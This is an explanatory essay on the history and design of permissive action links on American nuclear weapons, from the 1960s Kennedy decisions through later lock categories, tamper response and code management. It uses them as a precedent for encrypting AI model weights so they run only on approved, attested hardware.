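# Permissive action links on nuclear weapons as a precedent for use-controlled AI models

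## What a permissive action link is, and what a use-controlled AI model would be

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. The United States decided in 1962 to install PALs in weapons it kept in Europe. The soldiers who guard or load such a weapon don't need to know its code, so they can have the weapon without being able to set it off. Between 2024 and 2026, several writers on artificial intelligence proposed a comparable arrangement for AI models. The owner of a use-controlled model would store it in encrypted form, and it would run only on approved hardware after a key holder had released a key.

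Both locks are meant to make something useless to a person who has it, or may get it, when its owner doesn't want them to use it. They matter when guards and vaults have failed, or when the owner has deliberately placed the object in someone else's custody. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) writes in *The secret code is 00000000* that PALs were meant to protect against physical capture, because American weapons were stationed with allied forces, or so far forward in West Germany that an invading army might overrun them.

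### The lock inside the weapon

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, gives the official American definition. A PAL is a device, built into a nuclear weapon system or attached to it, that prevents "arming and/or launching" until someone enters a set code or combination. The device can include outside equipment and cabling that activate components within the weapon.

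Read literally, that definition also covers a lock on a missile. Bellovin counts a lock as a PAL only if it is integral to the weapon. An older safety manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), supports him by listing PALs among the warhead's features and the coded locks on missiles and bombers under a separate heading. The narrower definition is more useful because it identifies the protection that stays with a weapon when someone removes it from its launcher.

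Official documents make limited claims about what a PAL achieves. The 1996 manual describes it as delaying a deliberate unauthorized act. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024), an order that binds the agency's weapons laboratories and plants, likewise defines use control as measures that ensure timely authorized use while "precluding or delaying unauthorized nuclear detonation". Delay may be enough if other people can recover the weapon before the lock is defeated. The same order requires measures to help recapture or recover a stolen weapon, and the Department of Defense's security standard requires its forces to regain control at once if they fail to keep intruders out.

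Getting around the lock is called a bypass, and a thief who can do it does not need the code. Some warheads therefore carry further devices. An active protection system automatically destroys or damages critical components when it senses an attempt to reach them, which is more generally called a tamper response. A command disablement system lets a person make the warhead inoperable without an explosion. According to the Department of Defense, neither system is on every weapon. Bellovin writes that the PAL itself lies within the weapon's tamper-resistant barrier.

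### One authorized use, from order to arming

The government classifies its joint manual on handling PAL codes, so outsiders have to piece together how an authorized use works from accounts of its parts. One example is the use of a B61 bomb stored in a vault under an aircraft shelter in Europe. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S./NATO Dual Capable Aircraft* (2022) authorizes only one type of nuclear bomb, the B61, for the American and allied fighters that can carry either conventional or nuclear bombs.

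Only the president may order a nuclear strike. According to the Congressional Research Service, he first identifies himself to officers at the Pentagon with codes that he reportedly carries on a card known as the "biscuit". The command centre then turns his choice into an emergency action message. In *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle (2025) reports that this message is only about 150 characters long and contains the strike plan, the time, authentication codes and unlocking codes.

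The next step is to authenticate the order. According to Knight-Boyle, missile crews open a locked safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. For a bomb that an allied aircraft will carry, the order must arrive by two routes. The Department of Defense explained in 1996 that NATO commanders authorize the allied unit to carry out the mission, while American commanders authorize the American unit with custody of the bomb to transfer and release it. The American unit hands over the bomb only when it has a valid order through both routes. Current Air Force rules still require American custody until an authenticated message permits the transfer, even in an emergency.

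Someone then enters the enabling code, which physically unlocks the weapon, and the PAL stops blocking the arming circuits. When this happens varies with the weapon and the aircraft.

Unlocking a bomb does not arm it. Switches called stronglinks still isolate the parts needed for detonation from any significant electrical energy. One stronglink operates only when it receives a pattern of long and short pulses that signals human intent. The weapon does not store this pattern, and a person must supply it. The other stronglink operates on a signal that the weapon generates when its sensors detect the expected flight path. Once both have operated, the weapon can detonate as designed.

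Stronglinks are meant to prevent accidents, although they resemble a second pair of coded locks and the Department of Defense compares them to a combination lock. Engineers choose signal patterns that lightning or static electricity will not reproduce. Before the proper signals arrive, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident. These figures do not cover an adversary who has studied the weapon, because his actions are not random. Bellovin points out that the inputs to these mechanisms originate outside the tamper-resistant barrier, so an intruder could presumably fake them.

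### Locks on the missile, the aircraft or the launch centre

For most of the American strategic arsenal the PAL has done its work long before any order arrives. Blair, Philippe and Weiner (2020), in *Right of Launch*, explain that PALs protect warheads mainly in storage and transit, and that personnel unlock those for silo-based and submarine-launched missiles before fitting the warheads. These missiles carry over 80 per cent of deployed American strategic weapons. (Knight-Boyle's description of a message with codes for "missiles and warheads" sits awkwardly with this account, and the public record does not settle the difference.)

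From then on, the restraint is a launch-control lock, a coded lock on the missile, aircraft or launch centre. Missile crews cannot launch without a code sent from outside, and a circuit on strategic bombers prevents the crew from pre-arming bombs or cruise missiles until they receive a code. The 1996 manual calls the version for intercontinental missiles the Positive Enable System and the version for bombs and cruise missiles the Code Enable System.

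What a lock protects depends on where it is installed. Bellovin gives the example of a bomb detached from its missile. Nobody can launch the missile without defeating its launch-control lock, but that lock doesn't protect the detached bomb. If the bomb has no closed PAL of its own, only its safety mechanisms can keep whoever has it from detonating it. Conversely, a PAL doesn't stop a pilot from taking off with a locked bomb.

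Bellovin and other specialists call a launch-control lock a "use control system" or "coded switch system", but government documents use "use control" for every feature and procedure that helps control a weapon's use, including PALs. Some disputes about whether American weapons were locked in a given year arise because people are referring to different locks.

### The code and the order

According to Knight-Boyle, the president's code proves that he is the president but unlocks nothing, so the common belief that he carries "the nuclear codes" is a misconception. The authorization message is the authenticated order that permits use, while the enabling code makes use physically possible. They may be sent in the same transmission, but a crew may have either one without the other.

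Blair and colleagues work through the second case. A president who chooses a limited strike would normally release a selective code, which allows crews to fire particular missiles at particular targets. If he feared losing contact with his forces, he might also release codes for follow-up strikes, or even a universal code that would let missile and submarine crews launch everything they had. If he decided against further strikes after the first, the codes would still work, and neither the crews nor the command posts would need him to identify himself again. To stop the old codes from working, the National Security Agency would have to issue new ones and couriers would have to carry them to the forces. This often takes a full day at a missile base and can take days or weeks for a submarine, which must first return to port. The scenario is inferred from published procedure and nothing like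 it has happened, but it shows that a lock which checks a code cannot check whether the person entering it still has permission.

Rules cover some of what the lock cannot. The U.S. Air Force forbids anyone to expend a nuclear weapon without a valid and properly authenticated order. The prohibition also applies to a crew whose bomb is already unlocked, but it relies on the crew to obey.

### Always and never

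With any of these devices, a nuclear weapon must always work when the president properly orders its use and never work otherwise. Insiders call this the always/never rule, and scholars call it the always/never problem or dilemma. Giles David Arceneaux of the University of Colorado applies it to command systems, saying that weapons should always launch when ordered and never without proper authorization. The Department of Defense's version is broader because its "never" also covers accidents.

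Each demand is manageable alone, since a weapon with no lock is ready at any moment and a weapon kept in pieces under guard is very hard to misuse. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who writes that the military commands were in effect "asked to do the impossible". For deterrence, political leaders wanted forces that could strike a wide variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice on any day of the year.

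A PAL helps ensure that a weapon is never used without authorization, but makes it somewhat harder to ensure that the weapon always works when its use is authorized. The code has to reach the right person and the mechanism has to accept it, possibly during an attack. The Congressional Research Service puts the flight time of a missile from Russia at around 30 minutes, and cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The Department of Energy therefore requires protection against two opposite failures. "Deliberate unauthorized use" includes theft as well as unauthorized detonation. "Denial of authorized use" is any unauthorized act that would stop a weapon from working when it should, including acts that only create the perception that a critical component is faulty.

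### Model weights and how to lock them

An AI model like those behind current chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights until the model's output fits the training data. To answer a question, the program converts the text into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into text a fragment at a time. Almost everything the model has learned is in the weights.

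Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but copying one takes very little. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a readable copy of that file, software that matches the model's design, and enough hardware can run the model or train it further, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. A thief can copy the file and leave the owner's original in place.

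Companies often keep a model's weights on their own servers and let customers send questions to those servers. The login is roughly like a launch-control lock, because it doesn't protect copies of the weights taken from the server. It also does little for an owner who wants to run the model on someone else's machines. A lock that stays with the weights needs three components.

Encryption turns the file into random-looking data that only the right key can decrypt. A 256-bit key has about 10^77 possible values, too many for anyone to find the right one by trying them all. But a processor ordinarily needs the weights in readable form to compute with them, and methods of computing directly on encrypted data remain impractical for wide use.

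A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, meant to prevent the machine's operator from reading the weights while the processor decrypts and uses them there. How well it protects them from someone who owns the machine and can open it up depends on the chip.

Remote attestation lets a key holder check a distant machine before sending it a decryption key. The machine's hardware produces a signed report identifying itself and the software it is running, and the signature depends on a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The key holder compares the report with a list of approved configurations and releases the key only if the report matches one of them.

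The table below pairs the parts of the two schemes. The comparison still has to be tested, because parts that have the same role may withstand different attacks.

| Nuclear weapon with a PAL | Use-controlled AI model | Apparent common function |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Model weights | The thing that must be useless to an unauthorized possessor |
| Enabling code | Decryption key | The secret that makes use possible |
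| Tamper-resistant barrier | Protected processor (trusted execution environment) | An obstacle to going around the lock |
| Code holder | Key holder | The person or body that can release the secret |

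## 1958 to 1962: American weapons in allied hands and the decision to lock them

American nuclear weapons came to Western Europe in the 1950s, when fear of the Soviet army was at its height, and the governments that received them asked few questions. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I* show that Bonn and Rome raised no objection and did not ask when or how anyone might use the weapons. (The Archive is a private research group in Washington that obtains declassified records and publishes them.)

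Washington also wanted allied pilots and missile crews to deliver some of these weapons, which raised a legal problem. General Maxwell Taylor wrote in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, July 21* that the executive branch interpreted the law to let a president transfer nuclear weapons to allies in peacetime only by treaty or by an agreement that both houses of Congress had approved.

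The U.S. government divided each system. The ally owned and operated the aircraft or missile, and Americans kept custody of the warhead until an authorized order released it. Custody had weakened by then. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission had originally held the weapons itself, but *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* describes a June 1956 agreement that let the commission designate military custodians and let aircraft carry complete weapons.

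In 1958 Congress changed the Atomic Energy Act to allow closer nuclear cooperation with NATO allies. The United States sold them aircraft and missiles built to carry nuclear warheads, and each sale created an expectation that the warheads would follow. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, later conceded that this was "putting the cart before the horse".

Some of these forces had to be ready to strike within minutes. An allied squadron normally kept four aircraft on quick-reaction alert, with nuclear bombs already loaded. Italy, and later Turkey, received Jupiter missiles. Allied crews operated the missiles, which also needed a key held by an American officer. The warheads still belonged to the United States, but only a guard or a key now kept allied pilots and missile crews from using them on their own.

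### The inspection of 1960

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, already suspected that American custody had become a formality. In early 1960 its members objected strongly to a plan to put American Genie air-to-air rockets on British fighters in peacetime, and the plan stalled. That November and December, five members led by Chet Holifield, a California Democrat, went to inspect the custody arrangements themselves.

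Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, travelled with them. He had photographed the Hiroshima attack from an accompanying plane. In *Harold M. Agnew*, Garwin (2015) credits him with leadership in developing postwar weapons and the means of controlling their use.

At a German airfield, Agnew saw one young American soldier with a carbine guarding fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear bombs. He asked the soldier what he would do if the pilots ran out and started to take off without permission. The soldier said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

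The National Security Archive, in a passage that Gizmodo reproduces, traces the story to Agnew's recollection years later. The details vary, and some versions leave open whether the airfield was German or Turkish. The dialogue may have been embellished in retelling, but the committee described the same weakness at the time.

In a letter of 15 February, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) told the new president, John F. Kennedy, that its members had visited more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Holifield, who signed the letter, warned Kennedy of the risk of unauthorized use and accidental detonation under a "fictional" custody system. He later told the Joint Chiefs' chairman that the Americans had effectively handed the weapons over.

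The Jupiter bases alarmed him most. Five days after the letter, he told colleagues that the Italians only had to hit the American officer with a "blackjack" to get his key, and that three rifle bullets could knock out a missile standing in a field. The National Security Archive's *New History of Nuclear Weapons Control (and Lack Thereof)* (2013) quotes both remarks from the transcript of a closed session.

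The committee's report covered much more than locks. The committee wanted at least two American guards with every weapon in transit, and American vehicles on hand to evacuate warheads in an emergency. It opposed the five planned Jupiter sites in Turkey and suggested Polaris missiles instead. It also asked for new ways of arming and disarming weapons to prevent misuse, for which Agnew had a proposal ready.

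### From a laboratory memo to a presidential order

On 5 January 1961, before the committee had finished its report, the heads of the Los Alamos and Sandia laboratories sent the Atomic Energy Commission a memo by Agnew on the need for a coded lock, with a sketch of a prototype. He argued for separating possession of a weapon from the ability to use it. With such a lock in a bomb on an allied aircraft, the United States could keep its promises to its allies without depending on a sentry to guard it.

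Holifield recalled that Agnew also wanted to guard against the seizure of weapons or a "Colonel's Revolt", and had suggested an electronic device with a master control in American hands.

Sources differ on the device's original name. The usual account is that "permissive" replaced an earlier, less inviting word. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records officials already using "permissive link" in February 1961, and Holifield was still using "Prescribed Action Link" in September 1962, so the two names evidently overlapped for more than a year.

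Marvin Stern, a Pentagon research official who took part in that conversation, put the idea to Gilpatric in a memo of 22 March. The State Department analysis *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961), by the department's lawyer John Pender, calls the memo a candid attempt to propose something constructive. No warhead had yet gone off by accident, but Stern thought there was some chance that one would. He expected a full electronic lock to take years, but a mechanical one could come sooner. It would stop unauthorized use, though not premature use by commanders in the field.

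Pender objected that the device could not prevent anyone from seizing a weapon, which is true of any lock of this kind. But he thought it would "probably remove the primary motive for seizure" (National Security Archive, *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part II*, briefing book, September 2020). A thief gains little from a bomb he cannot set off, provided he knows about the lock and believes it works.

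Kennedy stopped sending more warheads to Europe for allied forces. On 31 August 1961, during the Berlin crisis, he asked for urgent measures to strengthen control over the weapons already there. A task force under General Earle Partridge found that weapons in American hands were adequately safeguarded, but recommended steps to guard against the seizure of weapons assigned to allies. It also urged the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission to give priority to the permissive link.

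Shipments resumed before any locks were ready. At a meeting on 1 May 1962, recorded in *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962), Gilpatric told the committee that about 1,000 warheads would be sent for allied use, in addition to the roughly 500 sent earlier. Kennedy had attached conditions, including that the Jupiters get permissive links first and other weapons afterwards. When Holifield asked, Gilpatric admitted that the warheads would be sent before the links were ready. Senator Henry Jackson objected that this was proliferation, not dispersal.

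Four weeks later Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave him a memo on how quickly the government could fit locks and how much that would cost. Wiesner listed five programmes, each covering more weapons than the last.

| Alternative | Weapons to receive locks | Total cost | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on quick-reaction alert | $2.9 million | June 1963 |
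| II | All weapons for non-American NATO forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | $8.1 million | October 1963 |
| III | The same, with those British systems included | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
| IV | The same, plus American forces' weapons committed to NATO, except those on American systems in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| V | The same, plus the American systems in Britain and naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

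Wiesner judged the equipment imperfect but good enough for a crash programme, and the cost small enough for Kennedy to decide on policy grounds alone. He did not recommend any of the five options, and Kennedy chose the widest. On 6 June Kennedy issued National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), which committed the government to obtain locks for all nuclear weapons "now dispersed and to be dispersed to NATO commands", whether the weapons were for American or allied forces. He also ordered urgent research on more advanced devices.

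The order does not explain why it was so broad. The National Security Archive suggests that Kennedy may have rejected the narrowest programme because it seemed inequitable, and alliance politics support this. Locks on German and Turkish weapons alone would have signalled distrust of those two allies. Officials from the White House, State and Defense had been telling the committee that the United States needed uniform nuclear plans within NATO. When Kennedy kept the more powerful two-stage weapons off allied alert aircraft, he removed them from American ones too.

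The programme left out the Davy Crockett, a small nuclear projectile that infantry fired from a recoilless gun, because officials found the available locks too heavy for it. The order also excluded the bombers and missiles that Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range nuclear force, kept in the United States.

### The Joint Chiefs' objection

In the spring of 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that existing custody arrangements were satisfactory and that the need for operational readiness made absolute security impossible. After reading their paper, Pender had the uneasy impression that field units would use their weapons as they saw fit, without waiting for the president.

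More than a year later their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, gave a more careful version to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) in September. He accepted that locks were useful where foreigners might get hold of a weapon, but objected to hurrying them onto weapons that only Americans held. He said communications in a nuclear war would be "tenuous". If an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the codes, American troops might find their weapons inoperative, and the United States could be "disarmed in effect" by its own locks.

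Losing a headquarters is a more serious worry than a jammed mechanism because it could disable every weapon whose code the headquarters held, not just one. An enemy who knew this would have more reason to strike the headquarters first. Officials had already seen signs of this weakness. Holifield's group had found one base that relied on local commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's supreme commander in Paris, and Wiesner had spoken in February 1961 of a four-hour communication delay. The Partridge task force feared that an attack might destroy weapons in Europe before anyone could authorize their use.

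Wiesner had tried to answer the objection in his memo. The locks were simple, and he believed that most of those concerned now agreed they would not make the weapons less reliable. The code could be sent wherever an order to fire could be sent, and any real control already depended on such an order. A commander could hold the code at whatever level circumstances required, and in an emergency could give it to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would restore the readiness that existed before the lock.

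That reply works only if soldiers have to wait for an order anyway. If a commander has authority to fire when he loses contact with Washington, the lock prevents him from using it. Releasing the codes early solves his problem but removes the protection during a crisis, when unauthorized use is more likely. Wiesner's flexibility therefore left the choice between these risks to whoever set the rules for releasing codes.

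Many officers eventually accepted the locks for a different reason. The military had seen them as a restraint, but they could also give it more freedom to move its weapons. Weapons stored together in a few bunkers are easy to guard but also easy to destroy, so commanders who expect an attack want to scatter them. This puts the weapons nearer the front and in the care of more people. With a lock inside each weapon, political leaders could allow that dispersal earlier and still control the weapons' use.

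The events of 1962 show the same bargain at the political level, and its danger. The National Security Archive describes Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy as halting new deployments until plans for the locks were under way. They then allowed the warheads to be deployed on the basis of those plans, before the locks were in place. A lock that makes leaders willing to deploy more weapons may reduce the risk from each one without reducing the total risk.

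### Which threat the locks were for

Bellovin describes the main threat as physical capture, either by the allied forces around the weapons or by an invading army. The committee's evidence fits the concern about allied forces well. Holifield told Lemnitzer that the committee had wanted locks used "in a discriminatory way", to guard against saboteurs and spies where a weapon was surrounded by friendly but possibly unstable countries. He complained that the administration had gone further than the committee expected by including weapons on American ships.

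French generals seized Algiers on the night of 21 April 1961, in a revolt that some accounts misdate to 1960. On 25 April, before the revolt had collapsed, France exploded a nuclear device in the Algerian Sahara. The test is often cited as proof that an allied army could turn on its own government, and the usual account is that the government fired the device to keep it out of the rebels' hands. France had already carried out three tests at the site, so the timing does not prove that this was the motive.

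The device was also French, so it would not have carried an American lock. The episode cannot have inspired Agnew's memo or the committee's report, because both came earlier. But it did make a colonels' revolt seem less far-fetched to officials who were still deciding about the locks. Holifield was still worried about France in September 1962, after gunmen had put seven bullets through President de Gaulle's car. He feared that de Gaulle's successor might sympathize with the Algerian terrorists or the Communists.

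There is less evidence that the risk of capture by the Soviet army motivated the decision. Wiesner listed four possible objectives for a lock, in order of technical difficulty. It could stop an individual "psychotic", meet the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces under high tension or in combat, or make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that had seized it. He wrote that fully achieving the last would require further work on weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tried to bypass the lock. Kennedy bought the locks despite this limitation. The Davy Crockett got no lock, even though troops might carry it close to the front.

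Committee members worried about Soviet troops overrunning the forward weapons, but their remedy was to move the weapons back. They feared that an American or allied front-line commander, facing defeat by a stronger conventional force and the capture of his weapons, would decide on his own to fire them.

American officers were also an explicit concern. Wiesner's third objective covered "our own" forces as well as allied ones, and he thought the available locks would certainly deter them. Stern had gone further in February 1961, saying that command problems in the United States, in Strategic Air Command and the Atlantic Command, had led to the permissive link and that the same principles could apply in Europe. Yet the 1962 order did not cover Strategic Air Command's bombers at home, which would have been the obvious place to begin if Kennedy had mainly feared rogue American commanders. A general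 who served under the command's head, Thomas Power, later said he used to worry that Power was not stable.

Bellovin is right about where the demand for locks came from, if "capture" means seizure by an ally. But the term is too narrow to explain the decision itself, because the White House also wanted to prevent unauthorized use by people who held the weapons legitimately, including Americans.

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no permissive links. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. No invading army was near, and the order was meant to prevent a launch by the Turkish crews or the American custodians. But it relied on those same custodians to carry it out, and Holifield had already pointed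 out how easily someone could overpower one.

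## 1961 to 1987: how the locks were built to resist picking and bypass

The device that Harold Agnew sketched in January 1961 had two parts joined by a cable. One was a connector in an easy-to-reach place, such as near an access door, where a crew could plug in equipment and send a code. The other was a small coded receiver in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon. The receiver interrupted the arming circuits until the right code arrived, and the owner could change the code.

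The receiver did not have to be strong because it was inside the weapon, and anyone trying to reach it would have had to take the weapon apart and put it back together in working order. An allied pilot or a mutinous colonel probably couldn't do that before being stopped, but a foreign government with its own engineers and a few undisturbed weeks might. Jerome Wiesner had written to Kennedy in 1962 that protection against an organized group or foreign power would need further work.

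Sandia, the laboratory in Albuquerque that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, did much of that work. It says that its first PAL dates from 1960 and that it pursued advanced versions after Kennedy's order.

### From combination locks to coded switches

The earliest locks were mechanical and had a three-digit combination. Depending on the weapon, the lock blocked a space that a firing component had to occupy, broke an electrical circuit, or denied access to the arming controls. Later versions had four or five digits, so that two people could each know only part of the combination.

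Electromechanical switches followed, and the government gave them category letters. A declassified list, the US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975), matches several categories to weapons. The 1975 date comes from an archive's catalogue and must be too early, because the list mentions the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977. The table below combines the list with details from the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, and Elliott (2005), *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control*, a student paper at MIT. Elliott took many PAL details from Steven Bellovin, so agreement between the two is little additional evidence.

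| Lock | Code | What it added | Weapons that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 or 5 | A code that two people could share | Artillery shells, demolition charges, Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles |
| Category A | 4 digits | An electromechanical switch, which crews operated with a portable device plugged into the weapon | Pershing missile |
| Category B | 4 digits | Entry from the cockpit; checking, relocking and changing the code; a limit on tries in later models | B43 bomb, early B61 bombs |
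| Category C | 6 digits | A longer code, with a limit on tries | Uncertain; possibly a late form of Category B |
| Category D | 6 digits, with six valid codes per weapon | Group codes, training codes, codes that disable the weapon | Lance missile, later B61 bombs |
| Category F | 12 digits | A much longer code, combined with the features of Category D | B61 bombs for fighter aircraft |

To open a Category A lock, someone had to stand beside the weapon with the portable device. Category B allowed remote entry, so an aircraft could take off with its bomb still locked and receive the code by radio. The crew could also lock the bomb again if the order was withdrawn. Some aircraft never had this equipment. Elliott cites the B-1 bomber, whose crews flew with the PALs already unlocked and relied on a separate coded switch in the aircraft.

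Changing the code, or rekeying, matters because people remember codes. A code is no longer secure once a crew has used it in earnest or an officer who knows it leaves. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, units usually change the codes on a regular schedule.

Group codes let political leaders unlock some weapons and leave others locked. Any of the six codes in a Category D switch could permit arming, and different weapons could share some codes. If one code worked for every bomb at a single base and another for every weapon in Europe, a commander could unlock either set with one short message. Training codes made the weapon respond as it would to a real code but left it locked, so crews could rehearse the procedure without handling a real code.

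Elliott places Categories D and F in the 1980s, which is probably too late for Category D. According to the US Department of State list, Category D was originally designed for the warhead of the Lance, a short-range missile that the Army began to deploy in the early 1970s. Category F, the newest lock, did not replace Category D everywhere. In Elliott's inventory of the arsenal around 2005, the B61 versions for fighter-bombers had Category F locks, while the bombs for long-range bombers still had Category D. The strongest locks were on weapons that might be stationed with allies, the kind that had prompted the programme.

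### Guessing the code

Picking a lock means finding its code, and the simplest way is to guess. If the code is k digits chosen at random, a thief who can make n different guesses has an n/10^k chance of finding it. The time needed to try every code depends on how quickly the lock accepts guesses. The table assumes one guess a second.

| Digits | Possible codes | Chance of success in ten tries | Time to try every code |
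|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 17 minutes |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 5 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 28 hours |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 11.6 days |
| 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1 in 100 billion | about 31,700 years |

On average a thief would find the code in half the time shown. The early locks allowed unlimited tries, so their codes could delay a thief for hours at best. Elliott notes that the designers of Category A assumed the weapon would stay in fairly safe hands. A rogue officer surrounded by loyal troops could not work through ten thousand codes, but someone who had taken the weapon away could.

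Limiting the tries did more than lengthening the code by two digits. A thief with two weeks to spare will certainly open a six-digit lock that lets him keep guessing. If a four-digit lock stops him after ten tries, he fails 999 times in 1,000. (The ten is only an example, because the published descriptions give no figure for the real limit.)

A limit on tries also makes it safer to split a code between two people. If each knows two digits of a four-digit code, either one has only 100 possibilities left to try. Without a limit, one person could try them all alone in a couple of minutes. With a limit of ten tries, that person still has a one in ten chance of guessing the code. That is uncomfortably high, and it is one reason to prefer longer codes even when the lock limits tries.

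Group codes weaken this protection slightly. When any of six codes can unlock a weapon, each guess is six times as likely to be right, so ten tries at a Category D lock have about a 1 in 16,700 chance of success instead of 1 in 100,000. With a twelve-digit code, the added risk is trivial.

The limit on tries depends on a counter, which has to sit behind the same barrier as the lock. Otherwise a thief could reset the counter and have unlimited tries again. The limit also works only if the thief has a single copy of what he wants, so it would not protect a computer file that he could duplicate and attack as often as he liked.

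A limit on tries can stop a weapon from working when it is needed, which is the "always" side of the always/never problem. A crew under attack may mistype the code. If a person gets one digit in a hundred wrong, he will mistype a six-digit code about 6 per cent of the time and a twelve-digit code about 11 per cent of the time. He is unlikely to do that many times in a row, so a limit of several tries is tolerable for honest users. But a saboteur can disable the weapon by entering wrong codes until the tries run out.

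### Going around the lock

This arithmetic doesn't apply to a thief who bypasses the lock. A car thief who connects the ignition wires directly doesn't need the key, however complex it is. Peter Stein and Feaver (1987) use the ignition switch to explain the difference between picking a lock and bypassing it in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, a history of PALs. They write that the designers recognized from the beginning that bypass was the harder problem.

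Agnew proposed making the receiver hard to reach, but some of the first locks in service were apparently easier to reach than he had sketched. The political scientist Dan Caldwell wrote in 1987 that engineers at first attached PALs to a weapon's electrical circuitry. They saw that someone could "wire around" a lock there without much trouble, so they put later locks deep inside the weapon. They also disguised some of them. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, mentions false markings that would mislead anyone without the manual. He concludes that bypassing an early PAL was difficult but possible.

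Burying the lock and disguising it both delay a thief, but less so as the thief learns more. A manual would expose the false markings, and a set of drawings would show where the lock is and what it does. Size and weight limited how much designers could thicken the barriers, since a warhead has to fit into a bomb casing or an artillery shell, and a lock had already proved too heavy for the Davy Crockett. Even a thicker barrier would eventually give way to someone with good tools and unlimited time.

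In 1961 scientists at Livermore, the second of the two American laboratories that design nuclear explosives, worked on a system that would make a weapon unusable if anyone interfered with its PAL. According to Stein and Feaver, the scientists pursued this instead of an indestructible lock, and by 1964 they had shown that it would work. Designers later refined the system and built it into weapons with Category D and Category F locks.

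A thief who makes a mistake with a passive barrier can learn from it and try again the next day, but if the barrier disables the weapon, his first mistake may end the attempt. He also cannot practise unless he has other weapons to ruin. One weapon designer said that bypassing a PAL should be about as complex as "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". Entering too many wrong codes also disabled the weapon, so a thief could not switch between guessing codes and attempting a bypass when the first method failed.

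Stein and Feaver write that a weapon disabled in this way has to go back to the weapons plant for reassembly. This costs the owner money in peacetime and leaves them with one fewer weapon in a war. An enemy who could set off the tamper response from a distance could disarm the owner without a fight. The barrier therefore has to react to an intruder but ignore rough handling, storms, maintenance and perhaps the effects of nearby nuclear explosions.

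Some locks also let the owner disable the weapon. A soldier whose position is about to fall can enter a disabling code instead of an arming code. Donald Cotter, who had overseen nuclear weapons matters at the Pentagon in the 1970s, described violent and non-violent methods of making a warhead permanently useless in 1987. Elliott adds that weapons with Category D and F locks may be possible to disable remotely, but he cites an enthusiasts' website, so this claim is weaker than the rest.

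The techniques later spread well beyond weapons. The textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* traces much of the expertise in detecting and resisting tampering to efforts to stop people from misusing stolen weapons or control devices.

### Keeping the code out of the thief's hands

A thief could also get the code from the people and machines that handled it. When a crew used a portable plug-in device to change a warhead's code, the new code passed through the device and its cable. Anyone who could tap either one could learn the code without guessing it or cutting anything open.

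If a lock works by comparing an entry with a code stored inside it, an attacker may also be able to take it apart and read the code. Bellovin, who studied the published literature on weapon safety devices, draws from it the rule that the vital secret should not be inside the module at all. An attacker who understood every component would then still not know how to arm the weapon. Whether PALs follow this rule is not public.

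Jim Frazer, a retired chief cryptographer of the National Security Agency, said at a retirement event for the Sandia mathematician Gus Simmons that Kennedy's 1962 order had led the agency to invent public-key cryptography in the 1960s. Simmons agreed. Public-key systems encrypt a message with one key and decrypt it with another, so the owner can publish the first and keep the second secret. Another researcher, Matt Blaze, requested the order from the Kennedy Library, and Bellovin reports that the declassified part contained no hint of public-key cryptography. Bellovin thinks PALs are unlikely to have used the method, because no known public-key system is secure with keys as short as six or twelve digits. Engineers built a prototype public-key PAL in the late 1980s, but the government did not deploy it.

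The equipment for handling the locks' codes lagged behind the locks themselves until around the turn of the century. According to Sandia Lab News' *Modernized system to manage codes for nation's nuclear weapons complete*, the forces had accumulated several generations of code equipment over 30 to 40 years, and it had become hard to maintain. Sandia began work on a replacement, the Code Management System, in 1995. It went into operation for the weapons in Europe on 30 November 2001, and its field hardware fits into a kit the size of a small suitcase.

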